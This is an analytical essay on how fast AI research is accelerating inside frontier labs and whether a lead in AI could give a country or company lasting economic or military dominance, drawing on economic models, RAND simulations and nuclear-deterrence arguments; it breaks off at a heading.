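In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages and grouped them into categories. Claude then examined how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on a scale devised by Epoch AI.

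"Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervised. Claude at least collaborated with staff on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own. These figures show a rapid change in how Anthropic works, but Claude rated its own contribution. Its share of tasks may also differ from its share of progress, because the quarter it led may be mostly routine tasks that were never holding the company back.

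OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

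People still had to help with longer tasks. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that staff intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, but high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. People still chose research priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

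This work uses a lot of compute. The median OpenAI researcher used about $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A follower with few chips would have to choose between running agents like these, testing their ideas and serving customers. OpenAI also said that compute limits its own progress and might become a more important limit as other obstacles disappear.

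### Is AI research actually speeding up?

AI can speed up individual research tasks more than it speeds up research overall. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher's output can at most double, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. A reader made this point in a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

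Estimates of the productivity gain needed to double overall progress differ widely. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive, but estimated that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed that estimate. It offered a guess that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and cited another model that would put the figure at around eight.

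The best direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

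Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public case relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. On that index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The gap may exist because Anthropic understated its earlier scores or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. If Anthropic is really progressing faster than other developers, its lead would grow, but OpenAI's rough tie with Anthropic in November is evidence against a large lead. The most reasonable reading is that progress sped up by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, well short of the fourfold increase in the worked example.

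Forecasters disagree about how long the trend will continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quoted Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz also noted that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Todd based his projection on a few months of data, and the work Claude does not yet lead may be the hardest to automate.

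### What would settle the disagreement

Experts already disagreed along these lines in July 2025, when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy specialists. Toner and colleagues described four courses that automation might take. Two resemble Eth and Davidson's explosion and fizzle. In the third, AI takes over some tasks, but the tasks it cannot do, such as devising whole research programmes, still limit progress. In the fourth, people keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so they remain central to research even though it may move very quickly.

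If people remain essential to AI research, the leader's advantage still depends on staff whom competitors can hire, and ideas will continue to leak out when they leave. If AI can replace researchers completely, chips and access to the best model will matter more.

Toner and colleagues warned that new data might not settle the matter, because each side can explain away evidence against it. Those who expect slow progress will say that AI has automated only the tasks that are easy to specify and check, while those who expect an explosion will regard the remaining tasks as temporary obstacles. The 2026 figures fit both views, because agents do far more of the work than they did a year ago but very little of the planning.

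The workshop's report therefore recommended tracking the harder parts of research separately. It ranked research skills by difficulty, from engineering, through running experiments and proposing new ones, to setting the direction of a whole programme. Public tests of the easier skills are becoming too easy to measure further progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that AI systems' scores on a test of reproducing research results rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. Evidence about the hardest skills may come only shortly before full automation. Companies could provide more evidence by reporting how much compute they give to experiments designed by AI, whether they still hire junior engineers, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones.

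The pace of Chinese models is a more direct test of whether the American lead over China will widen. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had roughly matched the American models of the previous winter, when American progress was speeding up. If having models that good is enough to speed up research, Chinese scores should start to rise faster than their old trend within months of Kimi K3, and the American lead, measured in months, should stay about the same. If Chinese scores stay on their old trend while American scores continue to rise faster, the lead will lengthen, and a shortage of chips will be one of the most likely reasons.

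## Could a lead in AI become lasting economic dominance?

A country that led in AI could come to produce most of the world's output, but only if AI and robots replaced nearly all human labour and the leader kept its technology from spreading. Even then, it might have to stay ahead for several years, longer than any lead so far. Dominance looks more likely in RAND's simulations, largely because most of them start from a self-reinforcing technology gap. A single company is less likely than a country to become dominant, because it would have to build a huge industrial base before its rivals caught up.

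### Why a larger economy might pull away

In 2025 Tom Davidson of Forethought argued that the leading country might outgrow the rest of the world without using force. His scenario combines artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task people can, with robots that can do physical work. A country with both could use its output to build more workers, whereas today it can only build more machines. The extra workers would produce more output, which could be used to build still more workers, so growth would keep speeding up. Davidson acknowledged that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

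Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Davidson used a different equation for accelerating growth:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly growth depends on size. The growth rate equals k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. If k is 0.01 and two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1, the first initially grows 2% a year and the second 1%.

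| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

By year 40 a twofold lead has become sixfold. In year 50 the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth.

The smaller economy always reaches a given output 50 years after the larger one. As with AI models, the lead in time stays constant while the gap in size grows. In Davidson's more realistic example, the leader's economy is 50% larger and both grow by 3% a year, so the leader is 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, 14 years allows for seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large.

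### Trade and the need for half the world's output

Countries that trade grow partly as a single economy, but the equation treats each country as if it grew alone. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would be three times as large as the American one and would grow faster, so the American share would shrink. Davidson concluded that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

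He thought an AI lead might itself bring a country to that point. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the United States would produce just over 70% of world output. The same rise would take China's share from a fifth to two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and an AI leader would have to achieve a similar rise before others caught up.

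An alliance could start closer to the threshold of half of world output. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5%. The alliance would fall below half if it lost any one of them.

No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that stopped trading would have to rebuild whole industries. Davidson argued that this might not prevent it from dominating other economies. If the United States produced more than half of world output, and cutting off trade reduced output everywhere to a third of its former level, the United States would still produce more than half of the total and could go on to outgrow the rest of the world. It could also threaten to cut off trade to get better terms, or separate from other economies gradually. If economies were doubling every year or faster, it might accept a short period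 of slower growth in exchange for dominance.

This reply assumes that both sides lose the same fraction of their production. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its production while the others lost only one-third, its share would fall to about 43%. An AI leader could easily lose the larger fraction, because its AI workforce runs on chips that depend on suppliers in several countries.

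### Would the leader's technology spread?

Davidson was most persuaded by the objection that other countries would copy the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades in the 20th century by adopting technology that others had already developed. Followers could copy AI models, and they could also copy robots by buying one and taking it apart.

An AI leader would also have strong reasons to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries. Much of the new industry would therefore be built there. For example, German workers might build robots by following instructions from American AI. If the first generation of self-replicating robots were mostly abroad, the next generation probably would be too. American companies might still own many of the factories, but they would find it hard to keep the technology secret.

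A government that wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world's would have to block many foreign sales of new technology, even though those sales would make its own country richer. When an American company sells a new technology to a German one, both companies gain, but other foreign companies can then learn from the product without paying. The sale therefore increases American output but may reduce the American share of future world output. Companies have no reason to protect that share, so the government would have to.

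Davidson doubted that the United States would make this effort against other democracies. He thought it more likely if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies tried to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls. Overall, he tentatively concluded that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

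Such an effort might also set a dangerous precedent. In a group of 100 equally rich people, 51 could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group. Davidson thought a shared ideology might hold an alliance together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. The second reply is stronger, because an alliance has no government to stop its members from leaving.

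### How fast could others copy?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued that even a gradual transition could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, disagreed with Davidson in the comments under the essay. He expected copying to be far too slow. If the leader's AI made technology advance 100 times faster, foreign engineers would still need months to take a new product apart and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Kokotajlo thought that even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

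Davidson replied that foreign engineers would have powerful AI too, which would speed up copying as well as invention. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind the leader's would be much slower at both. Davidson accepted that this might be true during a software intelligence explosion. But he argued that once software approached its limits, followers' AI would roughly match the leader's, and they could still catch up if factories and robots took many more years to multiply.

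Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly a country can build physical industry. If the leader keeps its AI advantage for six months after it starts expanding its industry, its factories and robots would grow only 1.4-fold in that time if they doubled every year, but 64-fold if they doubled every month. Kokotajlo considered very fast doubling plausible, while Davidson was less confident. Nobody has evidence from a comparable economy, but doubling in a year would already be much faster than any economy has grown, so a six-month lead looks too short for lasting dominance unless industry grows even faster than that.

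### Making a lead permanent

A leader whose technology reached its limits would stop growing, and the others could catch up. Davidson suggested the leader might prevent this by claiming resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest would have vastly more energy than any economy on the planet.

If the United States temporarily produced 90% of world output and then took 90% of the solar system's energy, its lead would become permanent even though its share had not grown. Other countries might later match its technology, but they would have far less energy to use. A country with only 60% of world output would need another advantage, such as a large benefit from arriving first, to take nearly all the energy. Davidson left open whether such an advantage exists. The argument also assumes that other countries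 would let the leader take these resources, though they would have strong reasons to resist.

### Could a single company outgrow the world?

Davidson thought a company was unlikely to achieve lasting economic dominance alone, but that this was more plausible than it first appears. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. To get one, it might automate its research before anyone else, then use its better models to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its competitors.

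It would then have to build more physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings, than the rest of the world owns. Davidson put the world's stock at about $400 trillion, four times its yearly output. A company that started with $1 trillion of robots and factories that could copy themselves would have $512 trillion after nine months if they doubled every month, but only $1.7 trillion if they doubled once a year, as Davidson expected soon after AGI. He later decided that the company might begin this stage after a software intelligence explosion, when better AI could make the doublings much faster. He then found the scenario more plausible, but still thought it probably wouldn't happen.

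A company could control sales more easily than a country, because its managers can refuse any sale that would help competitors, whereas a government must restrain many companies that want to sell. But even the $1 trillion starting stock is roughly equal to the whole industry's annual spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026. American companies have rarely held first place for more than three months recently, and the company would need to hold its monopoly for much longer. The government would also have strong reasons to intervene if a company had more industry than any country.

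A monopoly might not be very profitable if it didn't last. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* describes a company filing that put its potential market at $28.5 trillion, about 80% of it in business applications. The worldwide market for IT and software is only $5 trillion to $6 trillion, so the essay concludes that most of the expected revenue must come from money now spent on office workers' wages. It argues that the first company to build AGI will not get the lasting monopoly that investors hope for. Competition would reduce profits, because much of the gain would go to customers.

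### RAND's model of a widening gap

Davidson's equation describes the growth of an economy but not how AI spreads through it. Tobias Sytsma's model in *Decisive Economic Advantage* does both. It follows two blocs, a leader and a follower, and measures three gaps between them:

- **Technology (x):** how productive each bloc's AI is.
- **Deployment (z):** how widely its economy uses that AI.
- **Hardware (h):** how much capacity it has to run the AI.

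The gaps are in logarithms, so 0 means equality, 0.7 means a twofold difference and 4.6 a hundredfold one. Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

change in x = φ + λ₁x + β × min(z, h)

change in z = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

change in h = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start and fade once it ends. Each λ describes how a gap affects its own growth. A negative λ means the gap shrinks as the follower copies technology or builds its own data centres. A positive λ₁ means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, as in an intelligence explosion.

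The other terms link the gaps. β is how much the leader's AI improves through wider use, and ρ is how much better AI widens its use. τ is how much a hardware shortage slows the leader's deployment. The income gap, y, combines the gaps in technology, deployment and ordinary capital. μ is how strongly extra income leads to extra hardware.

If hardware is plentiful and both λ₁ and λ₂ are negative, whether the gaps close depends on two products. They close if λ₁λ₂ is larger than βρ. In other words, copying must wear down the leader's advantages faster than better technology and wider use can reinforce each other. Sytsma's "scaling wall" and "development flywheel" scenarios fall on opposite sides of this line:

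| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ and λ₂ | −0.25 each | −0.2 each |
| β (use improves AI) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| ρ (better AI widens use) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| λ₁λ₂ | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| βρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| Result without hardware limits | The gaps close | The gaps widen |

The gaps in technology and deployment eventually halve about every four years in the scaling wall scenario, but double every year in the flywheel scenario. Because the gaps are measured as logarithms, each doubling squares the leader's advantage. In the flywheel scenario, a leader 1.5 times ahead in both technology and deployment would therefore be 2.25 times ahead after one year, about five times after two and more than 25 times after three.

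A shortage of hardware slows the flywheel but does not necessarily stop it, because the leader can use its extra income to build more capacity. Sytsma calls this the hardware-reinvestment loop. With the flywheel scenario's settings, the gap still widens if hardware limits deployment and investment adjusts quickly, but it doubles about every four and a half years instead of every year. The loop can work even if AI technology spreads fairly freely, since a follower may know how to build a model but lack the data centres to use it widely.

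### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing most of its settings at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment followed productivity quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half. Each run covered 20 years, and Sytsma recorded whether the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. To reach that threshold from equality within 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. At the threshold, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire yearly output.

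| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
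| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The gap closed in about a fifth of the model's runs, however long the head start was. Whether it closes depends on copying and feedback, so in the model a three-month lead can be enough for dominance and a two-year lead can be too little. When the gap widened, a longer head start only made it larger at the start and gave it more time to grow.

These head starts differ somewhat from a calendar lead, however, because they give the leader extra growth in technology, deployment and hardware all at once. At the highest settings, a 24-month head start would put the leader about seven times ahead in each. An AI company or country can be two years ahead in models without any such advantage in factories or customers.

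RAND counts every widening gap as a decisive economic advantage, but many of these gaps were small. In runs that stayed below the hundredfold threshold, the leader's income after 20 years averaged only about 30% higher than the follower's.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached the threshold, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology, meaning a positive λ₁. The hardware-reinvestment loop caused another 80. The flywheel alone caused only two, because deployment usually grew until hardware ran short. According to Sytsma's own summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to the threshold was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took three years.

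### How much depends on the assumptions?

The simulations do not measure the probability of dominance, because Sytsma chose the parameter ranges to explore possibilities rather than to match known frequencies. He drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs had self-reinforcing technology from the start. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. If three in ten runs had started with self-reinforcing technology, the share of all runs reaching that gap would have fallen from 51% to about 27%.

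The upper limit of 0.5 is also doubtful. Sytsma based it on Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation could speed up software research. He assumed a fourfold speed-up and counted half of software progress towards the technology gap, citing evidence for that share. He also assumed, without citing evidence, that the leader would keep a quarter of its extra speed after rivals copied its advances.

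Multiplying these figures gives an estimated yearly increase in the technology gap of about 0.5, measured in logarithms. But the model calculates each year's increase by multiplying the existing logarithmic gap by 0.5, so the increase grows as the leader gets further ahead. For a leader with a 50-fold advantage in technology, the gap would widen about four times as fast as the original estimate implies. A more cautious model would probably produce fewer extreme gaps within 20 years.

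The other ranges also make a widening gap more likely. Sytsma drew β and ρ evenly from 0 to 1 because nobody has measured them for AGI. Their product averages 0.25, while λ₁λ₂ can be at most 0.108 when both gaps shrink by themselves. So even with the fastest copying the ranges allow, the gap would widen for about two-thirds of the possible pairs of β and ρ if hardware were plentiful.

Another strong assumption is that AI can replace human labour perfectly. Each added AI worker then contributes as much useful labour as the first, and a shortage of people never holds back production. If some tasks still needed people, those tasks would limit production. Sytsma also worked through a version in which AI and people are imperfect substitutes. In that version, the feedback loops that run through deployment are weaker while human labour remains important, but they regain their strength as AI comes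 to do most of the work. The assumption therefore mainly affects when dominance could begin and how fast it could grow.

The model also leaves out third countries and trade in goods and services, which Davidson counts among the main reasons a leader might fail to pull away. Its feedbacks also don't weaken as the gap grows. Sytsma noted that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the gap would tend to become very large but not grow forever. The model is good evidence that a lead could reinforce itself through investment as well as research, but it does not show that this is likely.

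### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested two policies that a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's chips and supply chains and makes it harder for the leader to improve its AI. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower persuades other countries not to use the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

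| What drove the gap | Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology | Full-stack denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Self-reinforcing technology | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Deployment and investment | Full-stack denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Deployment and investment | Ecosystem containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if the technology was self-reinforcing and 6.9 years if it was not. Against self-reinforcing technology, strong denial worked about 25% of the time if the follower began while the gap was still small, roughly twice as often as when the follower began at a fivefold gap.

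Sytsma concluded that the timing of a policy matters more than its strength. The results support this best where technology reinforces itself. Where the gap came from deployment and investment, strong policies succeeded three times as often as weak ones when both began at a fivefold gap, and strong denial was only slightly less effective if the follower waited a while. But these figures come from only about 80 runs.

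The policies also did poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because they were small. Even strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, while the positive values of λ₁ go up to 0.5, so in most of these runs the technology gap kept reinforcing itself after the follower acted. A more drastic policy might have worked better, if any follower could carry it out.

That is a serious obstacle. Today, the leader uses export controls to restrict the follower's access to AI chips. To deny the leader chips, a follower would need to control something essential to making them, or have allies that did. An alliance that included the Netherlands and Taiwan might have that power, but China does not have it now.

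### What current growth forecasts imply

Current forecasts of AI's effect on output are far below what either argument requires. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, considers whether AI might separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did. It collects estimates of how much AI could raise output, mostly over about ten years. These include 0.9% to 1.6% for the United States from the economist Daron Acemoglu, 7% worldwide from Goldman Sachs, and 20% to 45% for the United States from a study for the Bank for International Settlements.

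Even the highest of these would not bring the United States near half of world output. If AI raised American output by 45% and left other countries' output unchanged, the American share would rise from a quarter to about a third.

All these forecasts assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. The Council also cited a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which machines can do every human task and output grows by 45% a year. If the United States grew that fast while the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, it would account for more than half of world output in a little over three years. Davidson's argument could therefore hold under full automation, but only if the United States kept the necessary AI to itself for those three years. The longest American lead so far was the 14 months Chinese developers took to match GPT-4.

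### How AI is spreading through the world economy

The gains from AI have so far gone to suppliers as well as to the country with the best models. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) described "a split global economy". According to IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026), investment in AI was helping a handful of chip-making economies, while war in the Middle East hurt countries that import energy and are outside the technology supply chain. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) also attributed the widening divide to AI and energy costs. This is evidence that AI can increase inequality between countries, but energy prices explain part of the divide, and the data-centre building boom may not last.

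Countries can also use AI heavily without developing frontier models. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that people in Singapore used Anthropic's AI 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's population, and people in Canada 2.9 times as much. Use rose with income, so the report warned that AI might reverse the recent tendency of poorer countries to catch up. The figures cover only Anthropic's products, which it does not sell in China, but they suggest that wealth matters more for adoption than having a leading AI company.

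Poorer countries may still benefit from cheaper systems. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that they do not need to build enormous general models, and recommends low-cost tools adapted to local languages and needs, some of which work through text messages or basic phones. But the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supplies, poor internet connections and a lack of skills among the obstacles to using AI productively. A country that can download an open-weight model in hours may still need years to build the power stations and train the staff to use it.

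A follower in frontier models could therefore still lead in deployment. Sytsma pointed out that China could gain an economic advantage without the best model because it can build infrastructure and use technology on a large scale. In the simulations of *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), the United States keeps a steady lead while AI mainly assists human workers, but China gains ground once AI agents produce goods and services independently. This result depends on the assumption that China's agents keep growing quickly in number and ability. Agents need chips, so China would first have to overcome its shortage of compute.

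## Could a lead bring military dominance, and how would rivals respond?

A lead of six to nine months, roughly what the United States has over China, would probably not bring military dominance over a country that can strike back with nuclear weapons. A lead of several years might, if the leader could turn better AI into weapons faster than its rivals could protect their forces. But rivals would have strong reasons to act before then, and their efforts to stop the leader could start a war even if dominance was not achievable.

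### The argument that a short lead could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a lead in AI could bring military dominance in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated Iraq's army, then the fourth-largest in the world, in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

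If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the same as the coalition's lead over Iraq. A lead of six to nine months equals only five to eight years. Aschenbrenner thought months could also be enough, but only in a rapid intelligence explosion. The leader might then have AI far beyond human ability while its rival's was still roughly at the human level, and might disable the rival's forces by hacking alone.

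A lead would bring military dominance only if AI yielded new weapons or cyberattacks, the leader built and deployed them, and they overcame the rival's nuclear deterrent. Cyberattacks are the furthest along and need no factories. The best American models can already complete long simulated attacks, but the government tests used a simulated company network, not a military one. The Gulf War is a poor guide to the other two steps because the coalition had spent years buying its weapons and training with them, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

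### Kokotajlo's argument from history and its flaw

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even gradual progress could give one side a decisive strategic advantage. He used the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country had been at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the world of 1910. This is doubtful because German tanks and aircraft needed fuel and parts that the world of 1910 could not have supplied in the same quantities.

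No country got 30 years ahead in that period, but a much shorter lead might have the same effect if AI made the world change far faster. Kokotajlo used a simple model to show how a project could get that far ahead. In the model, every project discovers ideas and either publishes them or keeps them private, and each can use its own private ideas and everything the others have published. The leader therefore needs only the largest private stock of ideas, even if the rest of the world combined discovers more. That stock grows because having more ideas speeds up research. Kokotajlo put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in this way at 30% or more.

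In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 300 private ideas and its followers gain 100 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If published research then speeds up and the followers gain 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. It would need 3,000 private ideas to stay three years ahead. He concluded that this would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century, unless the leader made a large part of the world's progress itself.

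The correction makes the argument depend on how much progress the leader keeps private. Kokotajlo guessed that a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a transition lasting several years. Automated research kept inside the company would raise its share of private progress, while distillation, theft and staff moves would lower it. He also stood by his claim that a 30-year lead had been enough for a decisive advantage since the Industrial Revolution.

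Kokotajlo had set out to challenge Paul Christiano's view that progress would be gradual. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and easily win a war, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He did not think a company could do the same. A company has no army, and Kokotajlo imagined it gaining influence over its own government rather than fighting one.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

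A nuclear power deters attack as long as it has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. In a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examined whether AI could remove this capability, and they explained their reasoning on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An attacker could try to destroy all the other side's weapons at once, cut communications between its leaders and their forces, or shoot down any weapons launched in return.

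| Target | How AI could help an attacker | What could still protect the target |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combining sonar, magnetic and satellite data; running underwater drones | The size and noise of the oceans; decoys that play recorded submarine sounds |
| Mobile launchers | Finding launchers in satellite images and shrinking the area to search | Netting, dummy vehicles, faster driving, attacks on satellites |
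| Missiles in flight | Telling warheads from decoys; designing lighter interceptors | Mass launches, cheap decoys, hypersonic missiles |
| Command networks | Hacking warning and communication systems | Separate backup networks, bunkers 700 metres deep, orders prepared in advance |

Many of these protections are cheap and don't require good AI. A follower can cover roads with netting even if its models are years behind.

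The attacker also has to destroy all of the rival's nuclear forces at once, because a single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker had a 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines, and each search was independent, it would have only a 60% chance of finding them all. With a 99% chance for each, it would still miss at least one about a tenth of the time. The searches might not be independent, since a new kind of sensor might find all ten submarines and a countermeasure might then hide them all from it.

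An attacker can't rehearse any of this, because a test against the real networks could look like the start of a war. Lalwani doubted that a president would stake the country on a system that appeared to have found every Chinese weapon. Even a successful attack on the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister may order a strike if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to trigger one automatically.

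Strategists disagree about whether a strike that destroyed most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons would be worth anything. Many academics think an attacker who destroyed 90% of Russia's weapons would still lose, because of the damage the remaining 10% could do. American policy has long been to limit that damage as far as possible, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If that view is right, AI could strengthen American threats long before it made a perfect strike possible.

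Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that disarming a nuclear power is mostly a matter of cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale thought that by the mid-2030s the leader in AI might be able to afford fleets of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads might also reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the taboo against launching one.

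Pimpale's own figures show that a tenfold cut in costs would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies examined, research, development and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall two- to threefold. To cut costs tenfold, AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of the remaining spending, which covers materials, components and production work. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some of these further savings. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. But the argument also depends on the follower's costs not falling, and a follower less than a year behind would soon have similar AI engineers.

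A programme of this kind would also take years and be visible from the start. The United States does not expect to launch the first satellite of its planned radar constellation until 2028. Winter-Levy thought better analysis of data a country already collects would be more dangerous in this respect, because a rival might not know its launchers had become easier to find. In his view, the outcome depends on whether AI creates new threats faster than the other side can adapt. Even in a software intelligence explosion, armies, bureaucracies and leaders would move at roughly their usual pace. But Lalwani accepted that such an explosion could change the calculation, and both he and Winter-Levy thought governments should prepare for one.

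A leader might also try to dominate without disabling its rival's nuclear weapons, but such attempts have a poor record. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, ten times the gap that Sytsma used as a threshold in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, and still can't make North Korea give up what it values most. The United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan against much weaker opponents that had no nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy took this to show that "decisive strategic advantage" combines several things that a country may have separately, such as better technology, the ability to win a war and the ability to impose a political settlement.

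### The American nuclear monopoly

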